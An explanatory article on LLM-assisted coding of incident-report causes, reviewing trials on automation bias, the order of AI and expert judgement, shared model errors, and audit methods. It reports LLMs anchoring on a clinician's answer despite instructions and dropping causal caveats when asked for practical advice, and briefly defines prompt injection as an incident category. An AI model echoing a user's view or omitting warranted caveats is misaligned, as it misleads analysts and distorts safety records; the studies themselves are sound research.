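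Average accuracy should not be the only consideration, since a team might reasonably accept a few more missed cases of fatigue if fewer mechanics were wrongly recorded as having broken a rule. The participants were also laypeople with little at stake, and their unaided accuracy on questions about carbohydrates was modest. An experienced analyst's first judgement should be worth more, so there should be more reason to protect it.

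One drawback of these designs is that people dislike them. Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how well a design reduced the acceptance of wrong advice and how much people liked and trusted it. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in conversations with LLMs, reports in its literature review that interventions that encourage people to deliberate can reduce over-reliance but receive less favourable ratings. A safety team that chooses a tool by asking analysts which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that influences them most. If the team imposes an unpopular version, some analysts may type anything into the first box to make the suggestions appear.

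### A trial of both orders with clinicians

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, almost all of them internal medicine specialists. They customized GPT-4 with a detailed prompt, without retraining it. For each written case, the system produced its own analysis, then compared it with the clinician's in a table listing each proposed diagnosis, who had suggested it, and the evidence for and against it. Clinicians could then question the system before submitting their final answers.

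The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians read the system's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians first answered using conventional sources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. Each clinician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps without knowing which group an answer came from.

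| | Average overall score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% | Not reported separately |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

Both groups' answers were significantly better than the clinicians' initial, unaided ones. The three-point difference between the orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9% (p = 0.026).

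That counts against the idea that experts should always go first, but the system was very good at this task. It scored 87% on its own according to the paper's results, or 90% according to its abstract, and neither group of clinicians did better. Everett and colleagues suggest that its analysis was more persuasive when clinicians saw it before forming their own view. If so, the influence that improved their answers here would make them worse with a tool that was often wrong. Liu's coding tool, which often disagreed with the reference coding, would be a poor choice to go first.

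The trial did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, and the researchers planted no errors. After clinicians who had already completed an answer saw the AI's view, their scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point out of four. Clinicians could therefore still improve or worsen an answer after committing to it. The trial had no group that revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time.

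Everett and colleagues also credit their design, because an earlier trial with the same cases had found little benefit from giving physicians an ordinary version of GPT-4. The synthesis may have helped by making disagreements visible. But the participants also differed, since 32% in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of the benefit came from the new workflow.

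### How the expert's answer influenced the AI

In the AI-second group, the system received the clinician's answer along with the case but was supposed to analyse the case independently. The prompt explicitly told it to disregard the clinician's input, but this did not reliably work. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group, matched by case. The system's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first ones. The next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the AI-first ones.

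Under the trial's design, the clinicians who went second read the system's list before answering. If their "initial" diagnoses were recorded after they read it, the 3% suggests that few of them simply copied the list. That would be evidence that anchoring doesn't fully explain their better scores.

A model's output may agree with an incident analyst's code because the analyst entered that code. If the first analyst records the loose fasteners as a skill-based error and asks the model to find gaps, the output might add evidence of forgetfulness and leave out the remark about night crews ticking the card at the end. The analyst might then feel more certain because the output looks like a second opinion.

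A team can avoid this by running the model on the narrative alone before the analyst starts, and hiding its analysis until she has saved her own codes. The model can then compare the two analyses. It might still favour its own codes, so the interface should also let her see both original lists side by side. In 10% of the AI-second cases in the trial, the system failed to display its comparison, which is a good reason to have ordinary software build the side-by-side display.

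Agreement between separate analyses is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated witnesses. The analyst and the model read the same narrative, and both may have learned from investigation reports that blame the person closest to the event. The shared blind spots Siddique describes would remain no matter how carefully the software separated the two analyses.

### What the extra step costs

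AI-second cases took 57 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not significant. Six clinicians in that group had not followed the instructions throughout, and some of them had pasted in only the case, without their own answers. When Everett and colleagues excluded those six, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Across forty reports, an extra 57 to 92 seconds each would add between 38 minutes and about an hour, although causal coding could take much more or less time than these cases.

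Clinicians did not seem to dislike going first. In both groups, at least 95% enjoyed working with the system and said they would use it in their daily work, though people who disliked such tools may not have volunteered for a paid study of AI. Even with a facilitator present, about one in seven of those who were supposed to go first departed from the procedure in at least one case. Analysts working alone with a backlog would have more reason to do so.

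Using an LLM for clerical work avoids the extra step and can give the analyst more time. However, it is hard to decide which tasks are clerical. Converting times to one time zone requires no view about the cause of an incident, whereas summarising the narrative does. A summary that leaves out the mechanic's remark about nights makes a memory lapse seem more likely, even if it proposes no cause. Siddique recommends dividing a safety analysis into individual activities and choosing an arrangement for each, but warns that misplacing the boundary between reasoning and auxiliary work can damage the analysis.

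### Writing as a way of understanding the failure

Software engineers who investigate outages disagree about whether drafting the report is clerical work. Hochstein (2026) argues in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* that it is part of the analysis. He accepts using LLMs for the tedious work of gathering data. But engineers who write the explanation in their own words have to check whether it fits the evidence they collected, and nobody has to do this if an LLM writes it. The LLM's draft may describe nonexistent connections between systems, or leave out interactions that mattered, and still make sense to a reader who does not know the details.

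Hochstein thinks using an LLM for incident reports is more dangerous than using one to write code or diagnose an outage in progress. Programmers can test the code, and a fix based on a wrong diagnosis will usually fail. There is no similar test for an incident report, and the consequences of a wrong one may not appear for a long time. The LLM also won't talk to the people involved.

A small experiment supports the link between doing the work and understanding it. Scientific American reports on 52 software engineers who completed a programming exercise with access to the web and instructions. Half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learnt, the AI group scored an average of 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Diagnosing failures is also the purpose of incident analysis. However, the experiment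 did not test incident investigation, and it had not yet been peer reviewed.

The usual reply is that writing takes time that an analyst could spend on evidence. An analyst who doesn't have to write five paragraphs can call the mechanic or check each sentence of the draft against the logs. The experts who assessed clinical trials with ROBOTO2 said they used the time they saved this way. Drafts may also include relevant details that a tired engineer would leave out. And an engineer who writes badly can still investigate well.

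The reply assumes that analysts will have time left over and will use it to check. Kramer and colleagues found no significant time saving when Google's analysts edited drafts. Hochstein doubts that people who want to avoid the effort of writing will put much effort into checking. Siddique expects managers to take any time saved, since they have a reason to tighten the schedule when a preliminary analysis takes minutes, and to tighten it again if the finished document doesn't show the damage. Analysts would then have to check under more time pressure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on how LLMs handle causal claims, cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation research as finding that people are especially likely to skip independent verification under cognitive load.

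Checking a draft also differs from building an explanation. An engineer can confirm that each sentence matches the logs and still not notice that the sequence makes no sense, or that an important system is missing. To notice such problems, she needs her own idea of what happened. She could form one by writing the whole report herself, but a few sentences written before she sees the draft might be enough. In the fastener case, she could write: "I think the night crew routinely ticks the card without checking. The remark about nights supports this. I would change my mind if the task cards showed different times for each check." If the draft then describes a memory lapse, she has a specific disagreement to investigate.

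This would suit a team investigating its own incidents better than the maintainer of a large database, who may have thousands of old reports and no chance to interview anyone. Before seeing any suggestions, the maintainer could code a random sample of reports and every report in which the tool proposes a violation. Draft and review could then be used for codes on which the tool has agreed well with independent coding. Selecting reports by the tool's proposals would leave out the violations the tool missed, which for Liu's tool was most of them, so the random sample would have to be large enough to include some.

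## Showing uncertainty, evidence and alternative causes

Whichever order a team chooses, information shown beside the tool's suggestion can help the analyst decide what to check and how carefully, but it can also make a weak suggestion look well founded. The table shows what a tool might display with the code "skill-based error" for the loose fasteners.

| Display | Example | What the analyst can check | How it can mislead |
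|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "82% confident" | Whether about 82% of past suggestions with this score were right | It looks precise even if nobody has tested it |
| Ranked candidates | Skill-based error, then routine violation | Which candidate fits the evidence better | The right code may not be on the list |
| Supporting passage | "The mechanic did not remember skipping the check" | Whether the passage is in the report and supports the code | A genuine quotation may fit another code equally well |
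| Evidence against | "most of us tick the card at the end" | Whether the code survives the objection | A weak objection makes the code look as if it has passed a test |
| No suggestion | "Withheld: two codes fit the narrative" | What further evidence would settle the question | An empty field can look like a finding that there was no such factor |

A confidence score is hard to check in a single case because it describes accuracy across many suggestions. A team can test it only against a reference coding, which experts may dispute. An LLM can also generate a percentage as text, just as it generates a rationale. Earlier research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* found that models' confidence in their own answers tracks accuracy to some extent, but is too high on particularly difficult tasks, where an analyst most needs a warning.

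### A traffic light for doubtful recommendations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such warnings help. The same group's 2025 trial had found that trained physicians did worse with flawed recommendations. In the new trial, 72 physicians trained in using LLMs diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

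One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the recommendation for that case, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the rating was the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 is also the model behind ChatGPT-5.1, which made the recommendations, so only the other two models were independent of them.

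Under the registered rules, the light is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if every rating is 100%. If the test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and produce a red light.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. The trial has so far been reported only in a preprint. The two cues always appeared together, so it is unclear whether the light, the accuracy figure or the combination helped. If only the accuracy figure mattered, a fixed notice giving that figure at the top of the screen would work as well as a rating for each case.

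The outcome was a score for the whole answer, including the evidence and next steps, not an error-detection rate. If the score averages all six cases and the cues made no difference to the three with sound recommendations, the gain on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 15 points.

The result may not carry over to a coding tool's own errors. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. But if GPT-5.1 codes the loose fasteners as a memory lapse, it may well rate that code highly, and so may the other two models. Errors should also be rarer in everyday use than three in six, so a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms.

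### Two candidates and highlighted words

A tool can also show the analyst alternative answers. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed such an interface for hospital incident reports in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*. When a staff member describes an event and presses "classify", the interface displays the two most probable event types with their probabilities and highlights the words in the description that most influenced the classifier. The staff member then chooses a type from a menu and records whether they agree with the classifier. But event types, such as "medication related" or "supplies", are easier to identify than causes.

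The classifier's first choice was correct for 95 of 126 test reports (75.4%), and the correct type was among its first two choices for 107 (84.9%). Showing the second choice therefore gives the reporter a chance to correct 12 of the 31 errors, but both choices were wrong for the other 19 reports.

Real use would be harder than the test because Chen, Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on only the seven most common of 25 event types, which covered 627 of the hospital's 861 reports. If it had to classify reports of all 25 types in the same proportions, the correct type would be among the two candidates only about 62% of the time (0.728 × 0.849).

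The software finds the influential words by removing words at random and measuring how the prediction changes. Two graduate students in human factors then judged whether any highlighted word was relevant to the predicted type.

| Highlighted words | Reports | Correct predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant | 93 | 78 (84%) | 15 |
| None relevant | 33 | 17 (52%) | 16 |

Irrelevant highlighted words are a useful warning of a possible error. A reviewer who checked only the 33 reports in which the classifier highlighted no relevant word would examine about a quarter of the reports and could find about half of the errors. In the other half of the errors, the highlighted words looked sensible. For example, the classifier highlighted "pitocin" (a drug) and "pump" in one report and chose "medication related", although the report belonged under equipment. Irrelevant words can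 also accompany a correct answer. In another report, the classifier chose the right type based on the words "our", "handle" and "or".

Chen, Cohen and colleagues had designed the interface but not tested it with users. They planned a usability study and acknowledged that the interface might introduce automation bias. The 75.4% and 84.9% figures are for the classifier alone and don't measure how well people would choose between its candidates.

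Showing reviewers two candidate codes might encourage them to compare the two, but it might also lead them to stop looking for others. For the loose fasteners, "skill-based error" and "routine violation" would show the reviewer both analysts' readings of the mechanic's behaviour. Both codes belong to the level of unsafe acts, so neither would cover the supervisor's responsibility for two hangars. An HFACS tool could reduce this problem by listing candidates for each level separately.

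### Repeated votes from one model

LLM output usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different codes. A team can run the prompt several times and treat agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence.

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) looked for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in 2,977 incident logs from a British police force. Because the logs were sensitive, they used a small Llama 3 model on a secure local computer. They split long logs into segments, which gave 3,850 segments in total, and had the model classify each segment five times for each indicator.

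The model first had to quote up to two passages that might indicate the problem, and then rate the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. If it found no passage, the answer was "none". It could not keep weak and moderate apart consistently, so Relins and Birks merged the results into three labels:

- No evidence: at least three votes for "none" and fewer than two for "strong".
- Strong evidence: at least three votes for "strong" and fewer than two for "none".
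- Uncertain: any other combination.

Under these rules, five votes for "weak" also count as uncertain, even though the model gave the same answer every time. Relins and Birks then reviewed 250 segments for all four indicators. The next table adds up their results.

| Label | Labels reviewed | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 638 | 99% |
| Strong evidence | 146 | 87% |
| Uncertain | 216 | 24% |

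So the votes were informative, especially when the model found nothing, but their reliability also depended on the indicator. Reviewers upheld only 16 of 34 "strong" labels for substance misuse, compared with 111 of 112 for the other three indicators. The model had treated a single instance of drug use as evidence of long-term misuse and confused alcohol with illegal drugs. If a model misinterprets an indicator, it can make the same mistake in all five runs.

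These errors distorted the totals. The model flagged some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but a statistical correction based on the human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%. For homelessness, the estimate fell from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model had treated people staying in a hotel or a hospital as possibly homeless.

The reviewers knew each label when they judged it, so anchoring may have raised the agreement. They also oversampled strong and uncertain labels, so the percentages in the table do not apply to the whole collection. The high accuracy of "no evidence" may not carry over to causal coding. When a person is drunk or homeless, a police log usually contains some sign of it, but a narrative can omit a supervisory failure entirely.

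### Why several models can agree and be wrong

Using different models rather than one model repeatedly should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models choose between two codes for 1,000 reports, and each model is wrong on 200. In the first case, their errors are independent. In the second, 100 reports contain a detail that misleads all three models, such as an account from a mechanic who doesn't remember skipping a check. Each model's other 100 errors are independent and fall among the remaining 900 reports.

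| | Independent errors | 100 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 632 |
| All three wrong | 8 | 101 |
| Models disagree | 480 | 267 |
| Unanimous codes that are right | 98% | 86% |

When models share errors, they agree unanimously more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. An analyst who accepted every unanimous code would miss 101 errors instead of eight, although no individual model is less accurate. Adding a fourth or tenth model would not reveal the 100 shared errors if the same detail misled it too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all models agree on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

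Real models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, however, at least one model was right. A reviewer who saw only the vote would not know that a minority had been right, which is a reason to display the dissenting codes.

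Choosing better models or different suppliers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that judged other models' output shared about as many errors with judges from other providers as with judges from their own. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently chose the same wrong answers, but the result was based on only 12 shared wrong answers and was not statistically significant. These studies used exam questions and ratings, and nobody has shown how far the same models share errors in causal coding. Some overlap seems likely, because the models would be reading the same incomplete narrative.

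*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares practitioners' ranking of security risks with the record of actual incidents. Three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, assigned each of 6,639 AI incidents to one of 20 risk categories or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson grouped the incidents by whether all three models agreed, two agreed or all differed, and they treat these tiers as a signal of confidence.

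Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, to 13% for weaknesses in the numerical representations that LLM software uses to store and search text. These figures are for categories, so they don't show how much more often unanimous labels were right than other labels. Precision was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions. Attackers often expose hidden instructions to override them, and the incident then fits two categories. If three models all chose the same category, the label would appear certain even though the definitions don't settle which category to choose, much as HFACS doesn't settle how to code overconfidence.

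To build their reference coding, Lambros and Wilson had a reviewer label each of 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then look at the models' votes and make a final decision. This kept the votes from anchoring the reviewer's first label. However, about 95% of the incidents were entries from software-vulnerability databases, and all 323 classifications they verified directly were of such entries, so the precision figures are a poor guide to narratives about people and organisations.

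### Withholding a suggestion

A tool that can identify its doubtful suggestions can withhold them, which researchers call abstention. In the police-log review, withholding the uncertain labels would have removed 216 of the 1,000. Reviewers agreed with about 97% of the rest. But they thought 23 of the 216 deserved the label "strong evidence", so the tool would have withheld its suggestions in some of the clearest cases. It would still have shown the 18 wrong "strong" labels for substance misuse.

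A team can also withhold all suggestions in a category that is usually wrong. In the least precise category in Lambros and Wilson's data, only about one suggestion in eight was right, so an analyst who sees them has to reject about seven wrong suggestions for each useful one. She could do better by looking for that factor herself.

The interface has to distinguish between a code that the tool withheld and a factor that it looked for and did not find. In the fastener case, a blank supervisory field could mean that the model found no evidence, that its runs disagreed, or that its designers left that level out, as Liu did. An analyst who takes all three to mean "no supervisory factor" will make omission errors. If the field instead shows a message such as "not assessed" or "runs disagreed, please code from the report", she can see that she still has to code it herself.

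When the LLM abstains, analysts need more time because they must code those reports unaided, and those reports are likely to be the difficult ones. The remaining suggestions will also be more reliable, which could lead analysts to check them less.

### How a request for advice removes causal caveats

A model may express doubt in response to one prompt but not another. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura wrote six business scenarios, each with a correlation but too little evidence to establish a cause. In one, firms that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

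Okumura gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 two prompts for each scenario. The academic prompt was a request for a logical examination of the causal relationships, and the practical prompt was a request for advice that a manager could use in a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named at least one specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder (something else that could have produced the correlation), but not if it only gave a vague warning like "please consider carefully".

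| | Cautious responses, by model |
|---|---|
| Academic prompt | 91.7–100% |
| Practical prompt | 6.7–18.3% |
| Practical prompt, after a request to reconsider | 73.3–100% |

The request to reconsider was a single sentence asking the model to look at its judgement again "from the perspective of causal relationships". It did not mention any specific weakness in the evidence, so the models could evidently identify the problems themselves when asked.

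Most of the cautious practical responses came from one scenario, where the question was "How should we judge this?" The prompts in the other five were requests for a recommendation or for help in explaining one, and only one of the 200 responses to them was cautious. This comparison was not planned in advance, and the scenarios differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a prompt such as "Give the root cause and recommend a corrective action" could lead the model to omit caveats it would otherwise include. A coding tool could first prompt for what the report establishes and what else could explain the event, and only then for a code.

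The experiment has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 of them, all from that model. None of the scenarios contained enough evidence for a causal claim, so a model that named a possible confounder in every answer would have scored perfectly. In incident analysis, a caveat on every code would be almost as useless as no caveats, because the analyst would not know which codes to check.

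### A wording scale for causal claims

Caveats are more useful if they separate different kinds of evidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes an example from that database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. The database's taxonomy of technical failures marks each annotation as "known" or "potential". It also stores passages from the reports and the annotator's rationale, because public reports are often incomplete.

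*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes how annotators choose these labels. When a report has few technical details, they also consult the labels of earlier incidents and the knowledge of technical experts. This is sensible, but a "potential" cause may then rest partly on what usually causes such incidents. If analysts count it like any other cause in their statistics, the usual explanation becomes more common in the database without any new evidence for it.

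Two levels also don't distinguish what a witness claims from what the evidence confirms, which matters when someone's conduct is in question. The following four-level scale is an illustration, not an established standard.

| Status | Rule | Wording for the loose fasteners |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The report presents it as an observation or a record | "The day crew found three fasteners loose." |
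| Claimed | The report attributes it to someone, without confirmation | "According to the mechanic, most of the night crew tick the card at the end." |
| Inferred | The analyst or tool reasons from passages in the report, and names an alternative | "The mechanic may have skipped the check out of habit, given the remark about nights. A memory lapse is also possible." |
| Unknown | The report contains no evidence either way | "The report does not establish whether the procedure required a second inspection." |

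A code should have the same status as the weakest step in the reasoning behind it. The incident report mentions the five night shifts but does not link them to a cause, so the code "Adverse mental state: fatigue" is inferred, even though the tool can quote a passage for it.

A second analyst can check the status against the report, which is an advantage over words like "probably". The status also needs its own field in the database, because if it appears only in the rationale, it will be missing from the statistics. With a separate field, a safety manager could see, for example, that 35 of 40 routine violations are inferences before deciding to spend money on enforcement.

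Most contributing factors will be labelled "inferred", so the alternative cause named for each is more informative than the label. A tool can also present an inference as a stated fact. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears in the report, but a person has to decide whether it supports the claim.

### When explanations help and when they increase reliance

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, found that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone.

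In the fastener case, "the lack of recall points to a memory lapse" gives the analyst a reason to accept the code but no way to test it. She would have to pull a month of task cards to find out whether the night crew ticks them all at the end of the shift. If the tool retrieved the cards and sorted the entries by time, she might see within a minute that the ticks always appear together at the end. That would support the mechanic's claim about the night crew but would not prove that the mechanic skipped this check deliberately.

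Quick checks can also create false confidence if they test the wrong thing. Confirming that the mechanic's words are in the report takes a few seconds, but it doesn't establish why the fasteners were loose. An analyst who has confirmed that three quotations are genuine may think she has also verified the code.

Showing evidence against a suggestion could help the analyst by giving her something specific to test. The system in Everett and colleagues' trial listed evidence for and against each diagnosis, but the trial did not measure that feature's effect separately. The tool would also have to find the strongest objection, and it might miss the remark about nights for the same reason it proposed the wrong code.

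An experiment by Liu and Gao suggests that claims of safety may need more checking than claims of a fault. They asked LLMs to look for vulnerabilities in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were fabricated. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

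Prompting the models to be more careful did not reliably help. A separate verification step worked better. A model first checked each note against the code, and the auditing model was then told which notes had failed. When false assurances were present, this step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant.

The reviewers in this experiment were LLMs, so the results may not hold for human analysts. If people react similarly, "no supervisory factors found" is a riskier message than a wrong supervisory code, because it gives the analyst nothing to check. The tool could instead list what it searched for and which records it had. In the loose fasteners case, the list would show that the tool had neither the roster nor the interview notes.

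## Checking that the final judgement is the expert's own

Even with a sensible order of work and a good display, an organisation may not know whether its analysts weigh the suggestions or simply approve them. A signature identifies the person responsible for the record, but it does not show whether she spent half an hour with the task cards or clicked "accept" after two seconds. The override rate can also hide poor checking, although it is easy to calculate and seems more informative.

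### Override rate and error-detection rate

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 incident reports belong under the code "procedure not followed". A tool proposes the code for all 200 and, wrongly, for another 80. Reviewers remove it from 32 of those 80 and keep all 200 correct suggestions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 32 ÷ 280 | 11% |
| Error-detection rate | 32 ÷ 80 | 40% |
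| Reports with the code after review | 200 + 48 | 248 |
| Inflation of the count | 48 ÷ 200 | 24% |

The analysts rejected 11% of the suggestions, but only 71% were right, so they missed most of the errors. A manager who saw only the rejection rate might be reassured, because the analysts are rejecting some suggestions and seem to find the tool right nearly nine times out of ten.

Reviewers who rejected 32 suggestions at random would have the same override rate, but on average they would remove nine wrong codes and 23 correct ones. The final count would again be 248, but 71 of those codes would be wrong and the error-detection rate would be 11%. If a better tool made 20 errors and reviewers caught 16 of them, the override rate would fall to 7% while the error-detection rate doubled to 80%.

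Overrides can also make decisions worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates. An override count would include all those decisions as signs of active oversight.

### What happens to the 48 surviving errors

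Suppose analysts working without the tool the year before correctly found 200 cases in 1,000 reports, and the workplace hasn't changed since. The new total of 248 looks like a 24% rise. If an update then halves the tool's errors to 40 and reviewers still catch 40% of them, the total falls to 224, a drop of about 10%. A manager who ran a compliance campaign in the meantime may credit the campaign for the drop.

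The errors can also change which cause looks most important. For example, the 48 reports might really describe unclear or outdated procedures, which are a factor in 230 reports altogether. If each report can have only one of the two codes, the database would show 248 cases of people not following procedures and 182 of poor procedures, when the true figures are 200 and 230. The organisation would probably spend money on enforcement when it should be rewriting its procedures. In 48 records, it would also wrongly blame someone for not following a procedure.

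Developers may later use the same records to train or test another tool, although 19% of the reports with this code should not have it. Measured against the reviewed codes, the original tool would have a precision of 89% instead of its true 71%. Schroeder and colleagues found this kind of inflation with assisted labels. A new tool that made no mistakes would seem to miss 48 cases, giving it a recall of 81%. The team might reject it, or train it until it reproduced the old tool's errors.

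### Planted errors and blind double coding

A team can measure error detection directly by planting errors, as researchers did in the mammography and physician experiments. It needs reports whose coding it can defend, for example with task cards or logs. It replaces the correct suggestion with a plausible wrong one in some of these reports and, to test for omission errors, removes a correct suggestion from others. It then mixes the altered reports into the normal queue, counts how many errors the analysts catch, and restores the correct codes before anything enters the database. Analysts should know that these tests happen, but not which reports were altered.

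If analysts catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated error-detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in a team, but not to rank individual analysts. The estimate is also probably too high, because errors are easiest to plant in clear cases, where they are also easiest to catch, and people who know about the tests may check more carefully.

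Blind double coding uses real suggestions, so it includes the ambiguous reports too:

1. The team draws a random sample of reports, some with a suggested code and some without.
2. A second analyst codes them from the original evidence, without seeing the tool's output or the first analyst's codes.
3. Where the two analysts differ, a third person settles the code without knowing which analyst used the tool.
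4. The team compares the settled codes with both the original suggestions and the final record.

In the example, the sample should come from all 280 suggestions. If the team sampled only the 248 codes that survived review, it would see none of the reviewers' corrections and could not calculate an error-detection rate. A sample of 100 suggestions would contain about 29 wrong ones, of which reviewers had corrected about 11 or 12. With so few errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. The team also has to sample reports without the code, because the tool may have missed cases.

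Two analysts can disagree without either having made a mistake. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose a procedure for finding out why an LLM disagrees with human labels. A reviewer reads five to ten of the disputed documents and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the human label was wrong or inconsistent, the codebook was unclear, or the case needs a new rule. Tai and Li revise the codebook only if the same unclear clause causes most of the disagreements reviewed.

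The same questions can arise between two analysts, who may disagree, for instance, about whether "procedure not followed" covers a mechanic who did the torque check but ticked the card an hour later. Until the team decides, neither is wrong, and a reviewer who changed the suggested code has not necessarily corrected an error.

The second analyst also needs the same training as the first. One codebook that Tai and Li examined covers statements about the results of European summits. Its original coders, who had trained together, reached an agreement coefficient of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. An untrained auditor would therefore find many "errors" that only reflect the team's unwritten habits, some of which the team ought to write down.

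### Logs and rules about evidence

A log of an analyst's first and final codes can show how suggestions change her mind. The software has to save her first code before it displays the suggestion, and should record which documents she opened between the first code and the final one.

| First code | Suggestion | Final code | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine violation | Skill-based error | Skill-based error | The analyst switched, and the team should look for the evidence that changed her mind |
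| Routine violation | Skill-based error | Routine violation | She kept her own view, which may be right or wrong |
| Skill-based error | Skill-based error | Skill-based error | She reached the same code without seeing the suggestion |
| None | Skill-based error | Skill-based error | Nothing about her own judgement |

An analyst may have a good reason to switch to the tool's suggested code, since the suggestion may point to a passage she overlooked. But if she often switches without opening another document or citing another passage, she may be deferring to the tool. The team cannot tell from the log which code was right, so it still needs planted errors or double coding.

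When analysts see the suggestion first, every report falls into the last row. The team could instead hide the suggestions for a random share of reports and compare the totals. In the example, analysts would use "procedure not followed" in about 20% of reports without suggestions and 25% with them. This gap could easily be due to chance if the team hid suggestions for only 50 reports. Even if it hid them for half of the 1,000 reports, the gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

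A team can also set rules about what counts as a reason for a code. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used GPT-4o to apply six codes to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed whether new open-source projects had succeeded. One of the researchers then audited 360 of the assigned codes. The auditor could use GPT-4o's rationale to find the relevant passage and classify an error, but had to use only the email and the code's definition to decide whether the code was valid.

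Under this rule, an analyst who read "the lack of recall points to a memory lapse" could use it to find the mechanic's statement, but not to justify the code. She would have to cite the statement or the task cards and explain how they fit the definition. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that reading the rationale might still have anchored the auditor. An incident team could reduce this risk by having auditors save their verdicts before they open the rationale.

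The audit also showed why a test before deployment is not enough. GPT-4o had scored an F1 of 0.74 to 1.00 (the maximum) on a test set of emails, depending on the code, but across the full collection, 8% to 53% of the codes it assigned were invalid. One common error was to treat a debate about a criterion as evidence that a project met or failed it. Such debates were rare in the test set, and the researchers recognised their importance only after the audit, when they also tightened their own coding rules. An incident tool could make a similar error by assigning "procedure not followed" to a report in which staff only discuss whether a procedure applied.

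### A second model as reviewer

Audits take time, so Dunivin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could review its own codes. In a separate request, it received the email, the code's definition, the first rationale and a description of the two kinds of error that the auditor had found. It was supposed to reject a code only if none of the reasons given for it held up. The researchers used this review for the four codes with the most errors.

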